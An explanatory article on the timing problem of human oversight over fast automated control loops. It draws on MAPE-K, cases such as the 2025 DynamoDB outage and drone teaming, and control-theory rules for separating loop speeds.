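# Slow Human Oversight of Fast Automated Loops: What MAPE-K and Multi-Rate Control Imply

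## Feedback loops, MAPE-K and the people who supervise them

An automated control system measures some quantity, compares it with a target, acts to close the gap and repeats the cycle. Cloud services, power grids, vehicles and groups of software agents use such systems, and many complete a cycle in a few seconds or less. A human operator who gets an alert has to notice it, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, which often takes minutes and sometimes hours. Human oversight of fast automation is therefore partly a problem of timing, since a person with full authority to intervene can still act too late to change anything.

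Computer scientists have a standard model of self-managing systems, MAPE-K, and control engineers have a much older theory of loops, delays and sampling. MAPE-K shows where a person could take part in such a system, and control theory helps determine whether their actions there will take effect in time.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat is the feedback loop most people know. Suppose someone sets it to 20 °C, the setpoint, and the thermometer reads 18 °C, the measurement. The difference of 2 degrees is the error, and the thermostat's action is to switch the furnace on. As the room warms, the measurement rises and the error shrinks. At 20 °C the furnace goes off until the room cools again. Engineers call this feedback because the result of each action returns as the next measurement. The glossary of IBM's *autonomic computing* (2001), the manifesto behind MAPE-K, also uses a thermostat to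 define feedback control as a process that keeps reducing the difference between a machine's output and a target value.

The thermostat can correct the temperature without identifying why the room is cold. If a frosty night or an open window leaves the room 2 degrees too cold, the thermostat switches on the furnace either way. But the loop corrects only what it measures. If the thermometer hangs over a radiator, the furnace will shut off while the house is still cold, even though every part is working.

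The householder is also part of the system, but may adjust the dial only twice a day while the furnace switches on and off dozens of times. A loop's period, or cadence, is the time it takes to complete one round, and the householder's is far longer than the furnace's.

### The five parts of MAPE-K

Controlling a furnace takes only one comparison and one switch. Software that manages a fleet of servers may have to combine hundreds of readings and choose among several remedies for the same problem, so designers divide the process from measurement to action into separate functions. In MAPE-K, these functions are monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and all four use shared knowledge, the K. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the managed system, which does the work users care about, from the managing system, which contains the loop. Sensors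 carry readings from the managed system to the loop, and effectors carry changes back.

| Part | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Raw readings from the sensors, such as response times, processor load and error messages | A symptom, which combines the readings into a description of a situation that may need attention |
| Analyse | The symptom, together with the goals in the knowledge base | The type of change needed, or nothing if the system is meeting its goals |
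| Plan | The type of change | A plan, which may be one action or an ordered series |
| Execute | The plan | Commands to the effectors, which change the managed system |
| Knowledge | Policies from people, and readings and results from the other four parts | Goals, limits, known symptoms and a model of the managed system, for any part to use |

The labels for what passes along the chain (symptom, change type, plan) come from *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a presentation by IBM's director of strategy for the programme. Lecture slides from the same year trace a single pass through the loop, in which no person appears (IBM, 2004). An application server with a goal of 99.5 per cent availability between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. emits an error event because a file it depends on is missing. The monitor correlates the event with others and identifies a symptom. Analysis runs the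 symptom through a decision tree to find a treatable cause and the best corrective action. Planning turns that action into steps, here checking a file path and configuring it, and execution carries them out.

Knowledge is the least obvious of the five parts, and for oversight perhaps the most important. It often includes a model of the managed system, and Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, explain what the model is for: the manager can apply a planned change to the model first, check whether the result breaks any constraint, and only then touch the real system. The model always lags the system a little, which matters once timing comes in. Knowledge also holds the policies, which do for a fleet of servers what the dial does for a furnace. Huebscher and McCann describe three forms:

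- An action rule gives a condition and a response. When 95 per cent of the web servers' response times exceed 2 seconds and spare machines exist, add servers.
- A goal policy gives only the desired state, such as a response time under 2 seconds, and leaves the manager to find the actions.
- A utility function gives every state a score, so that the manager can still choose the least bad state when it cannot reach a good one.

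The programme that produced MAPE-K has ended, but *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, a 2026 paper on running telecommunications networks, still presents it as a reusable feedback structure. Today's AI agents have the same loop structure. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) describes such an agent as essentially a language model that runs tools repeatedly until a stop condition holds, reading each result before selecting the next step. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), designers also build these agents to ask their users for approval during a task, so the user is also an overseer.

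### Where IBM's programme put people

Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, introduced autonomic computing in a speech to the National Academy of Engineering on 8 March 2001, and the company published his manifesto that October. Horn took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. Huebscher and McCann credit a project of DARPA, the US military research agency, with pioneering, a year before IBM's announcement, the use of probes and gauges to monitor software and an engine to adapt it.

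Horn's main complaint was complexity, but Horn also stressed speed throughout, writing that interconnected systems called for decisions and "responses faster than any human can deliver". A single server might have hundreds of possible configurations, a company might have thousands of servers, and there were often only minutes or seconds to choose a configuration. Ganek and Corbi (2003) reported in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* that operator error accounted for about 40 per cent of computer outages. They blamed this on systems too hard to understand and on pressure to decide within seconds, rather than on poor training. Huebscher and McCann point out that signals between Earth and NASA's deep-space probes take so long that mission control cannot send new commands quickly, so the probes have to make some critical decisions alone.

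The five-part diagram appeared in January 2003 in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003). It shows an "autonomic manager" with monitor, analyse, plan and execute arranged around knowledge. That April, IBM released a blueprint that set out structured control loops for products from different suppliers.

Kephart and Chess expected people to stay involved, with their role changing in stages. Automation would at first only gather information for administrators, then suggest courses of action, and later make and carry out lower-level decisions itself. People would end up making fewer decisions, mostly at a higher level, and the system would carry out each one through many smaller decisions and actions of its own. People would still supply the policies, a consequential job because the many automated decisions that followed would magnify any error in the goals. The system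 would also report problems such as resource overload to human operators and offer them alternatives.

Telford set out an architecture for this division of labour. Some managers adjust resources directly, while others, called orchestrating managers, translate business goals from above into narrower goals for the managers beneath them. The managed system of an orchestrating manager is therefore another loop, and a person who writes business policy acts on the whole stack from the top, through several layers of translation.

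Setting policy is less of a one-off task than the early papers suggest. In *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart (2005) reported that colleagues' observations of system administrators at work suggested policy-making would be more iterative than many had imagined. In his hypothetical example, a rule to patch the operating system every four months looks easy to program, but there might be good reasons to postpone a particular patch, such as incompatibility with other software or a system too busy to take down. Kephart concluded that people would have to revise policies repeatedly. He also listed as a serious open problem how to choose rules for when the system should act and when it should alert a human.

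Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) argue in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* that any feedback control system aims to remove humans from the loop, and that MAPE-K therefore does not explicitly address how humans and machines interact. Their version, developed for emergency-response drones, adds human activity to every part of the loop. Monitoring collects data on the operator's workload and response times as well as on the drones. Analysis feeds continually updated displays, because a static snapshot goes out of date within seconds, while a person is still studying it. People can change the mission's plans and take manual control of a drone during execution. The criticism is fair about what happens within the loop, because Kephart and Chess had people set policies and receive alerts but said little about what a person should do while the loop is running.

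### In, on and over the loop

Ganek and Corbi described five levels of automation, and the top three put staff in three distinct positions. At the "predictive" level the system recommends actions and staff approve and start them. At the "adaptive" level the system acts, and staff manage its performance against agreed service levels. At the "autonomic" level business policy drives the system, and people monitor the business and alter its objectives. These come close to the positions that writers on oversight now call in, on and over the loop:

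- Human in the loop: the loop cannot act until a person approves. The person stands between plan and execute.
- Human on the loop: the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. The person reads what monitor and analyse produce, and intervenes at execute.
- Human over the loop: a person sets goals, limits and escalation conditions beforehand and revises them afterwards. The person works on knowledge, which the other four parts use.

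An escalation condition is a rule, written in advance, for when the loop must hand a decision to a person.

People use the terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces "human in the loop" to several separate origins. In aviation, the phrase meant a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it meant a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, it meant a person whose responses help train the model. Two systems described as having a "human in the loop" may therefore have little in common.

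*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's causal distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person in the loop is necessary for the process to produce any output. A person on the loop is outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, modify or override the output. Baum and Laux conclude that only the second position is oversight proper, since someone who must approve every output has become a component of the process. That conclusion can be disputed, because an approver who sometimes refuses is surely overseeing something, but the distinction still matters for timing. A loop that needs a person's approval can run only as fast as that person approves, while someone who corrects it from outside doesn't slow it down and has to catch up with it.

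Besides having to catch up, a person on the loop can override the automation and still have it working against them. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which the automated trim system wrongly registered too steep an angle and pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to bring it up. The system's designers had not provided a way to detect this kind of conflict.

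A designer can combine these positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering them according to the stakes, with people over the loop to approve the system, on the loop to monitor it, and in the loop for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

### A running example

An example with fixed numbers lets us compare the positions. An automated manager adjusts an online service's capacity every 10 seconds to keep response times near a setpoint. Each change takes about a minute to show its full effect, which is the service's settling time. One operator is on call and needs 5 minutes from alert to effective action. The numbers are illustrative, and real loops and operators can be much faster or slower.

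Suppose the manager begins to make a harmful adjustment at noon, and an alert goes out at the same moment. By 12:01 the manager has completed six cycles, and the first change has only just shown its full effect. By 12:05, when the operator's response first takes effect, the manager has completed 30 cycles. If the alert went out two minutes after the trouble began, the manager would complete 42 cycles before the response took effect.

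## What MAPE-K assumes about time

The running example has three durations that are easy to confuse: the manager's loop period of 10 seconds, the service's settling time of about a minute, and the delay of 5 minutes before the operator's response takes effect. The MAPE-K model includes none of them, but whether a MAPE-K loop works depends on their relative lengths.

### Period, delay and settling time

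A loop with a short period can still respond slowly, just as buses that leave every 10 minutes can take an hour to reach the terminus.

Delay is the time between an event and the effect of the response. Suppose the manager takes a reading every 10 seconds, and demand for the service jumps just after one. Almost 10 seconds pass before the next reading, then the manager has to analyse and plan, and then new servers have to start. Taking a reading every second would save at most 9 seconds of waiting for the next reading, and it wouldn't speed up the later steps.

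Settling time depends on how close to the target is close enough. Cámara, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties*, define it as the earliest time after which the error stays inside a chosen band:

t_s = the smallest t such that |y(t′) − y°| < ε for every t′ ≥ t

Here y is the measurement, y° the setpoint and ε the tolerance. A response time that overshoots its target has not settled, and if it never stays within the tolerance band, the settling time is infinite. The formula describes how a whole loop approaches its setpoint. With the final value in place of the setpoint, it also describes how long the managed system takes to show the effect of a single change, which is what settling time means in the running example.

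Actions within the same loop can have different delays. The paper's test case is RUBiS, an auction website whose manager can add or remove servers, or leave optional content such as recommendations out of some pages. Adding a server takes time, while the paper treats the time to remove one as negligible. For a manager like this, a mistaken removal therefore takes longer to reverse than a mistaken addition.

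### Four conditions the diagram needs

The MAPE-K diagram in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* has no clock. The same drawing fits a loop that runs every millisecond and one that runs every month. That generality has probably helped the model to last, but a loop built from the drawing will work properly only under certain conditions:

- The data are still true when the manager executes the plan.
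- The effect of the last action is visible before the manager chooses the next.
- The environment changes more slowly than the loop can respond.
- Separate managers differ in scope or in time scale, so that they don't work against each other.

Only the condition about separate managers has a direct basis in the original paper, where Kephart and Chess wrote that control might need newer paradigms when there is "no clear separation of scope or time scale". The other conditions are inferred from how the loop works.

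Applied to the running example, the conditions give different results for the manager and for the operator.

| Condition | Automated manager, every 10 seconds | Operator, 5 minutes from alert to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data still true | Usually holds, because readings are only seconds old | Doubtful, because the manager completes 30 cycles in the meantime |
| Last effect visible | Fails, because six cycles pass before a change has its full effect | Holds, because a change settles well within 5 minutes |
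| Slow environment | Holds for the daily rise in demand, fails for a 30-second surge | Holds only for changes that last well beyond 5 minutes |
| Separate managers | Fails if another manager adjusts the same servers every 15 seconds | Time scales differ by a factor of 30, but operator and manager can change the same capacity |

Unlike the operator, the manager can act again before its last action has taken effect. Suppose the service is 10 servers short and a new server takes a minute to start working. Every 10 seconds the readings still show a shortage of 10, so a manager that relies only on its readings orders 10 more. By the time the first 10 servers start working, it has ordered 60. The designer can prevent this by making the manager wait a minute between orders, or by having it record pending orders in the knowledge base and subtract them from the shortage. A loop can therefore run faster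 than its managed system settles, but only if its designer accounts for actions that have not yet taken effect.

The condition about the environment is hard to check because a manager's environment includes other managers. Kephart and Chess pointed out that even when outside conditions are stable, agents that learn or optimise keep adapting to one another. They reported that optimisation methods which assume a stationary environment had failed badly in systems of many agents. A designer who sets the loop's period by how fast customer demand varies may therefore miss faster changes in the behaviour of other managers.

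### A stale plan at Amazon

On the night of 19 October 2025, an outdated plan cut off new connections to DynamoDB throughout Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on this database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events in detail.

DynamoDB sits behind a large, changing fleet of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. Programs find a load balancer through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, so automation has to keep the DNS records current. Amazon divided this work between two kinds of component. A Planner monitors the load balancers' health and capacity and periodically produces a new plan listing load balancers and their weights. Three Enactors apply the plans to DNS, running independently in separate zones so that a failure in one doesn't stop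 the updates. In MAPE-K terms, which Amazon does not use, the Planner monitors, analyses and plans, and the Enactors execute.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one last applied. It then works through the service's endpoints, the names that programs connect to, and retries any endpoint that another Enactor is updating. That night the process went wrong as follows:

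1. One Enactor had to retry several endpoints and fell far behind.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. Another Enactor picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint. It then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age at the start, and the result no longer held.
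5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. The endpoint lost all its addresses, and the inconsistent state left behind prevented every Enactor from applying further plans.

The Enactor made the right comparison, but too early. Repeating the comparison as part of the write would have stopped it from applying the old plan.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained the delay in a talk (automatic transcript from Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). An Enactor needs a lock before it can update an endpoint, and if it fails to get the lock, it waits and tries again. These failures normally fall evenly on all three Enactors, but that night the same one failed several times in a row. Howard said the team had considered that an Enactor might install a slightly old plan, which the next update would correct, but this plan was much older than they had imagined. The design therefore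 assumed a limit on how old a plan could be when it arrived, but nothing enforced that limit. The lock stopped two Enactors from writing at once but didn't make them write in the right order.

Amazon's times show how long people needed once the automation had failed.

| Time (Pacific) | Event | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | New connections to DynamoDB start to fail | 0 |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS state as the source | 50 minutes |
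| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers have restored all DNS information | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 2:40 a.m. | Old cached records have expired and customers can connect | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| 2:20 p.m. | The wider disruption ends | 14 hours 32 minutes |

According to Howard, the team's pagers received hundreds of alarms, and one that pointed directly to the cause got lost among them. Many of the repair tools also depended on a working Enactor, the component that had failed. Faster diagnosis could have shortened the outage, but no operator watching the system had time to prevent it, because the addresses disappeared as soon as the clean-up deleted the plan.

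Two later failures in the same event involved other mistaken assumptions about time. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes. Many leases lapsed while DynamoDB was unavailable. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added work to the queue. The leases did have a time limit, but it was set for an ordinary night's workload. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to throttle incoming work and restart selected machines, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

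The health checks on Amazon's network load balancers then violated the condition about visible effects. Automation put new servers into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines failed their checks. The results alternated between failure and success, and each change took capacity out of DNS or put it back. The extra load slowed the checks themselves and triggered automatic failovers, which removed more capacity. Connection errors began rising at 5:30 a.m., monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers resolved the errors at 9:36 a.m. by disabling the automatic failover. The DNS automation had stalled by the time engineers repaired its records, but this loop kept acting for 2 hours and 44 minutes after the problem was detected, while people worked out what was wrong with it.

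### Windows, latency and coordination

By the time of the outage, researchers had spent more than a decade building timing into self-managing systems. One of their tools is Stitch, the Rainbow framework's language for writing adaptation strategies. In lecture slides, Garlan (2017) explains that a Stitch strategy chooses each action based on the observed effects of the previous one, with explicit delays to let those effects appear.

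A Stitch strategy is a tree in which each node has a condition, an action and a delay. One strategy in Cámara, Moreno and Garlan's *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) handles new devices on a network whose processing machines are all full. It activates another machine and allows 10 seconds for the result. If every device has a machine by then, the strategy succeeds. Otherwise, it ends with an error.

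This observation window makes the condition about visible effects an explicit rule, though the designer still has to choose the window's length. In the running example, it would have to be about a minute. The manager could still take readings every 10 seconds but would choose a new action only once a minute. With a shorter window, it would classify working changes as failures and make further changes on top of them. A much longer window would leave a failed change in place longer than necessary.

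A window helps a manager evaluate an action it has already taken, but the manager also needs an estimate beforehand of how long each action will take. *Stochastic Game Analysis and Latency Awareness for Self-Adaptation* (Cámara, Moreno and colleagues, 2014) defines an action's latency as the time from starting the action until its effect is observable. The paper's example is a news website facing a rush of visitors. The site can switch to plain text quickly, or it can start another server, which may take longer to boot than the rush lasts. A planner that compares only the end results may well choose the server, which could be ready too late to help.

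The same paper presents a planning algorithm that accounts for latency, so it can start slow actions before the site needs them. It achieved higher utility than an earlier algorithm that is optimal if actions take no time. Utility here is a score that combines speed, cost and quality of content. In the running example, a manager expecting a peak at 12:30 would order its servers by 12:29. The manager would have to predict demand and estimate how long servers take to start, and it could get either wrong. Moreno's thesis, *Adaptation Timing in Self-Adaptive Systems*, adds that a slow action can prevent a manager from making other changes until it finishes. The manager may then be unable to use a quick remedy when conditions change.

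Windows and latency estimates do not help when several managers act on the same thing at the same speed. *On Interacting Control Loops in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Vromant, Weyns and colleagues, 2011) describes this problem in roadside cameras that detect traffic jams. Cameras along the same jam form a group with one camera as its master, and every camera runs its own MAPE loop. If the master fails without warning, each of the others detects the failure independently and starts a repair.

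To solve this, the loops exchange messages and carry out the repair in stages. After detecting the failure, the cameras stop communicating with the failed master. The remaining members elect a new one, which collects traffic data from the group and then signals the others to resume. Each stage has its own round of planning and execution, because the cameras can't plan the later stages until the new master is elected. This coordination doesn't require the loops to run on different time scales, but each loop sometimes has to wait for the others.

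Alternatively, designers can give the managers different speeds. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (Weyns, Litoiu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a cloud system with a MAPE layer that decides over minutes and simple controllers beneath it that decide in milliseconds to seconds. The controllers also report how much computing capacity they would use if it were unlimited. The slower layer can use the way that signal changes over time to distinguish a brief shortage, which it can leave alone, from a lasting one that calls for reconfiguration. The paper tests the idea in a simulation of a simplified three-part application. Control theory addresses how large the gap in speed has to be.

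### When is it worth waiting for a person?

A Stitch action can also be a request to a person. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan used this to calculate when a system should wait for an operator and when it should go ahead alone. They studied software that collects readings from devices at renewable-energy plants. When new devices join and the active machines are full, the system needs another machine. The automated remedy activates a machine that is already in place but can attach only the new devices to it. An operator can redistribute all the devices among the machines, which takes longer but gives a better result. The researchers credit the operator's version with 150 extra data requests per second and the automated version with 80, at the same running cost.

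In the strategy that involves a person, the system sends an operator a text message and waits 50 seconds. If some devices still have no machine, it falls back on the automated remedy and allows that 10 seconds. The model gives the operator a probability of success that depends on training and stress:

P(success) = c × (10 − s) / 10

The stress level s runs from 0 to 10, and c depends on a training level t between 0 and 1. When t is below 0.4, c is a third of t; from 0.4 to 0.8, c equals t; above 0.8, c is 1. An operator with training of 0.6 and stress of 3 therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. For each combination of stress and training, a model checker, a program that works through every course of events a model allows, then added up the system's utility over 200 time steps, with performance counting for 80 per cent and cost for 20.

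| Strategy | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Always automated | 112.75 |
| Ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Whichever is better in each state | 118.17 |

Asking the operator first was better in 45.12 per cent of the modelled states. It was never better when training was below 0.4, even with no stress, or when stress was above 8. By the formula, a fully trained operator at stress level 8 has only a one-in-five chance of success. Asking can still be worthwhile at those odds because the fallback limits what the system loses when the operator fails.

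The paper reports that choosing well brings an average improvement of 8.93, or 7.94 per cent over the automated approach. That is the average difference between the better and worse options in each state, which is not the choice most designers face. A designer who now automates every time would gain 5.42, or 4.8 per cent, and one who now asks every time would gain 3.51, or 3.1 per cent. These two gains add up to the reported 8.93.

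No human subjects took part, and live experiments remain future work. The averages also treat every combination of stress and training as equally likely, so the 45 per cent is an average over those combinations, not an estimate of how often a real plant should ask for help. The model starts with the operator on site and free. In the model, stress lowers the operator's chance of success but does not slow the operator down, although slowness may be the bigger problem for a loop with a 50-second window. The model also runs actions strictly one after another, so it leaves out the case where the operator is still moving devices at 55 seconds, when the automated remedy has already begun.

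In the running example the operator needs 5 minutes, so a 50-second window would expire every time and the request would only add 50 seconds of delay. A 5-minute window would give the operator a chance to respond, but the manager would do nothing about the problem for 30 cycles. Whether any window is worth having therefore depends on how quickly people respond, which researchers have to measure.

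### Teaming people with faster machines

Cámara, Moreno and Garlan did their calculation before the system ran. Cleland-Huang and colleagues address slow human responses during the mission with MAPE-K-HMT, a human-machine teaming version of MAPE-K that they built for emergency-response drones. They trace two problems to the different paces of people and machines: people make plans from stale data, and they intervene after the machine has already completed an action. One of their remedies is an interface that offers only the commands that still make sense. For example, it disables the button for requesting video when a drone is flying home with its cameras off.

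MAPE-K-HMT has a waiting rule much like the one in Stitch. When a drone detects what may be a person but the detection is unreliable, it prompts the operator to confirm or reject the sighting. If the operator doesn't answer within a set period, the system logs the failure to respond and responsibility returns to the drone. The operator is therefore in the loop only when they answer in time, and otherwise on the loop. This fallback is less reassuring than the one at the energy plant, where the automated remedy was merely less effective, because it returns the decision to the drone whose detection was unreliable in the first place.

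Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, go further in adjusting the machine to the person. They observe that Kephart's earlier proposal for dialogues between people and self-managing systems drew on information systems and assumed that people had plenty of time to think. In their system, a drone can delay a task to give someone time to respond. The system also estimates each operator's workload from the number of drones and alerts on screen and from recent response times, and it can change its alerts when responses begin to slow. It keeps this estimate up to date, whereas the 2015 model used a stress value supplied by its authors. Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues tried several of these features in a simulator or in real flights, but only on their own drone system, and other kinds of work may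 need different features.

A difference in speed does not by itself prevent conflict. In one of the 2022 paper's scenarios, a drone hovers close to a river, and sunlight reflected from the water disturbs its altitude readings and triggers an automatic landing. The operator sees it descending towards the river and orders it to climb. Once the drone is flying itself again, the reflections trigger another landing, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. The paper notes that the machine often prevails in such conflicts because it is faster, and suggests detecting the repetition and restricting the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. Each order to climb counters one landing but leaves the landing rule in force. A single decision to suspend the rule near water would still apply the next time the readings jumped.

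## Time-scale separation: how slow and fast loops can be nested

In chemical plants and power grids, slow loops routinely adjust the targets of faster ones, much as a slow decision to suspend the drone's landing rule changes what its fast loop does. Control theory gives a figure for how much slower the upper loop has to be than the one below it. People can use that figure to judge whether they are slow enough, or too slow, to act as the upper loop themselves.

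### Cascade, multi-rate and hierarchical control

Engineers use three overlapping terms for loops that work at different speeds:

- In cascade control, the output of an outer controller is the setpoint of an inner one. The outer controller acts on the system only through the inner loop.
- In multi-rate control, parts of the control system update at different rates. One part may or may not set targets for another.
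- In hierarchical control, the layers have different kinds of task, such as deciding how much to produce and keeping a pressure steady.

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) describes a cascade for a distillation column. A slow controller for the product's composition sets the target for a temperature controller, which sets the target for a flow controller, which moves a valve. These three controllers do the same kind of job, but a plant may also have an optimisation layer above them that chooses targets from the prices of raw materials, products and energy, which makes the whole arrangement a hierarchy. Skogestad notes that people often make the decisions above the lowest layer and that most plants have no automatic optimiser.

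Mountain biking uses two control loops that run at different rates but do not form a cascade. The rider follows the trail ahead by sight, while faster reflexes counter the bumps. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) report that the commands from the two loops add up at the muscles.

The operator in the running example could work either way. An operator who changes the manager's response-time target is the outer loop of a cascade. If the operator instead adds servers by hand, the operator and the manager both control capacity directly, and the manager may well remove those servers.

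A cascade has practical advantages for whoever sets the target. The inner loop corrects disturbances in its own part of the system before they reach the quantity the outer loop controls. It also compensates for irregularities in the equipment, so the outer loop doesn't have to. Skogestad shows that with strong inner feedback, the flow through a valve follows its target almost regardless of how unevenly the valve responds. Similarly, an operator can set a target response time of 200 milliseconds without knowing how many servers that takes.

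### Treating the fast part as settled

Singular perturbation is the mathematical method for analysing a slow part and a fast part separately. Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler (2021), in *Sensitivity-Conditioning*, write the combined system as a pair of equations, given here with simpler letters:

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

Here x is the slow part, z is the fast part and ε is a small positive number. The smaller ε is, the faster z changes. To study the fast part, an engineer holds x constant and checks that z settles. To study the slow part, the engineer assumes z has already settled, solves g(x, z) = 0 for z and substitutes the result into the equation for x. If both simplified systems are stable, the full system is stable too, but only when ε is below some threshold.

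Picallo and colleagues give an example in which the threshold for ε is ½, with f = x − 2z and g = ½(x − z). If x is frozen, z settles at the value of x. The slow equation then becomes dx/dt = −x, so x shrinks to zero. Both parts are therefore stable when analyzed separately. But x would grow without z, and if z follows x too slowly, the correction comes too late and the whole system is unstable. At ε = ½ the fast part takes exactly as long to respond as the simplified slow part, so in this example the analysis holds only if the fast part is faster.

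Separation makes the system slower, because designers can rarely make the fast part as fast as they like and so slow the other part down. Picallo and colleagues propose instead giving the fast part a signal of how its resting point is about to move. In their example, this signal makes the system stable even at ε = 1. Computing it requires a model of how the resting point depends on the slow part, which designers don't always have. An operator does something similar by scheduling a target change in advance so that the manager can prepare for it.

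### How large the gap has to be

Two simple loops are enough to derive a rule of thumb. Let y be the measured quantity, y° the outer loop's setpoint for y, and r the target the outer loop currently gives the inner loop.

Inner loop: T dy/dt = r − y

Outer loop: dr/dt = k(y° − y)

T is the inner loop's time constant. After a change in r, y covers 63 per cent of the distance in one time constant and 98 per cent in four. The number k sets how quickly the outer loop corrects an error. If the inner loop were instantaneous, y would always equal r, and the outer loop would have a time constant of 1/k. The speed ratio s is the outer time constant divided by the inner one:

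s = 1/(kT)

Differentiating the inner equation and substituting the outer one gives a single equation for y:

T d²y/dt² + dy/dt + ky = ky°

This has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. Such a system either glides to its resting point or swings past it, depending on its damping ratio ζ. To find ζ, divide the equation by T and match it to the standard form, in which the coefficient of dy/dt is 2ζω and the coefficient of y is ω². Then ω² = k/T and 2ζω = 1/T, so:

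ζ = 1/(2√(kT)) = ½√s

When ζ is 1 or more, y reaches its target without overshooting. When ζ is below 1, y overshoots by a fraction exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of the change.

| Speed ratio s | Damping ratio ζ | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4% |
| 4 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 1.58 | None |

Suppose the outer loop has to cut response time from 300 to 200 milliseconds. If the inner loop is only as fast as the outer loop, response time falls to about 184 milliseconds before rising back to 200, so the service temporarily runs more servers than it needs. If the inner loop is four times as fast, response time settles at 200 without falling below it.

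Skogestad derives the same limit of 4 and recommends a ratio between 4 and 10, preferably 10. The extra margin allows for the inner loop slowing down. If it becomes half as fast, a ratio of 10 falls to 5 and there is still no overshoot, while a ratio of 4 falls to 2, below the limit. Skogestad also warns that loops start to interact and resonate at ratios of about 3 or below. The two-equation model shows a milder effect, with an overshoot of less than half a per cent at 3, but it leaves out pure delay, which can make oscillations grow.

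Software loops run in steps, and Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, give an explicit limit for that case. Both parts update at every step, but the slow part makes only a fraction δ of its full correction. The system is certain to converge if δ is below 1 and also below:

δ̄ = c_S(1 − c_F) / [L_FIX L_S(c_S + L_R)]

The constants have the following meanings:

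- c_F is the fraction of the fast part's error that can remain after one step.
- c_S is the fraction of the slow part's error that a full correction removes when the fast part has settled.
- L_FIX measures how far the fast part's resting point moves when the slow part changes.
- L_S measures how much an unsettled fast part distorts the slow part's correction.
- L_R measures how much the slow part's correction changes with its own state.

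For the two loops above, written as small steps, the three L constants equal 1 and c_S can be arbitrarily close to 1. The limit is then about (1 − c_F)/2, which corresponds to a speed ratio above 2. A ratio in this range guarantees convergence but still permits a little overshoot. Under this formula, a slow loop can make small changes often or large changes rarely.

### An operator who changes the target

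For nested loops, the relevant comparison is between the operator's 5-minute period and the time the manager takes to bring the service to a new target, which depends on the service's settling time of about a minute. The earlier factor of 30 is the wrong comparison here because it uses the manager's 10-second period instead.

If the manager gets the capacity right in one order, the service reaches 98 per cent of a new target in a minute, and T is about 15 seconds. If the manager needs three orders, a minute apart, the service takes three minutes and T is about 45 seconds. Suppose the operator reads the response time at regular intervals and immediately moves the target by the whole remaining error. The table lists the operator's interval divided by T, and the overshoots follow from the resulting sequence of corrections.

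| Time the manager needs | Operator acts every minute | Operator acts every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Ratio 4, overshoot about 2% | Ratio 20, no visible overshoot |
| 3 minutes | Ratio 1.3, overshoot about 14% | Ratio 6.7, overshoot about 0.1% |

An operator who acts every minute is therefore at the bottom of Skogestad's range in the better case and well below it in the other. Like the manager that ordered 60 servers instead of 10, the operator corrects the same error twice. Smaller changes would help. At a ratio of 1.3, moving the target by about a third of the remaining error each time would avoid the overshoot.

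At five minutes, the operator is slow enough in both cases. But the figures are for an operator who acts on a current reading. Acting five minutes after reading the screen adds a delay that the table doesn't include.

### What layers are good for

Slow loops would be hard to justify if they only had to stay out of the way of faster ones. Matni and colleagues explain what each contributes. They describe a common design with three layers:

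- Decision-making works slowest and chooses goals, such as the places a robot should visit.
- Trajectory planning turns those goals into a path.
- Feedback control works fastest, often more than 1,000 times a second in robots, and keeps the machine on the path.

The Apollo spacecraft divided guidance from control in a similar way. The upper layers have more time to compute and can look far ahead, while the bottom layer has to be simple because it has little time. The layers communicate only through defined interfaces. In Apollo, guidance passed a path down to control, which passed the tracking error back up.

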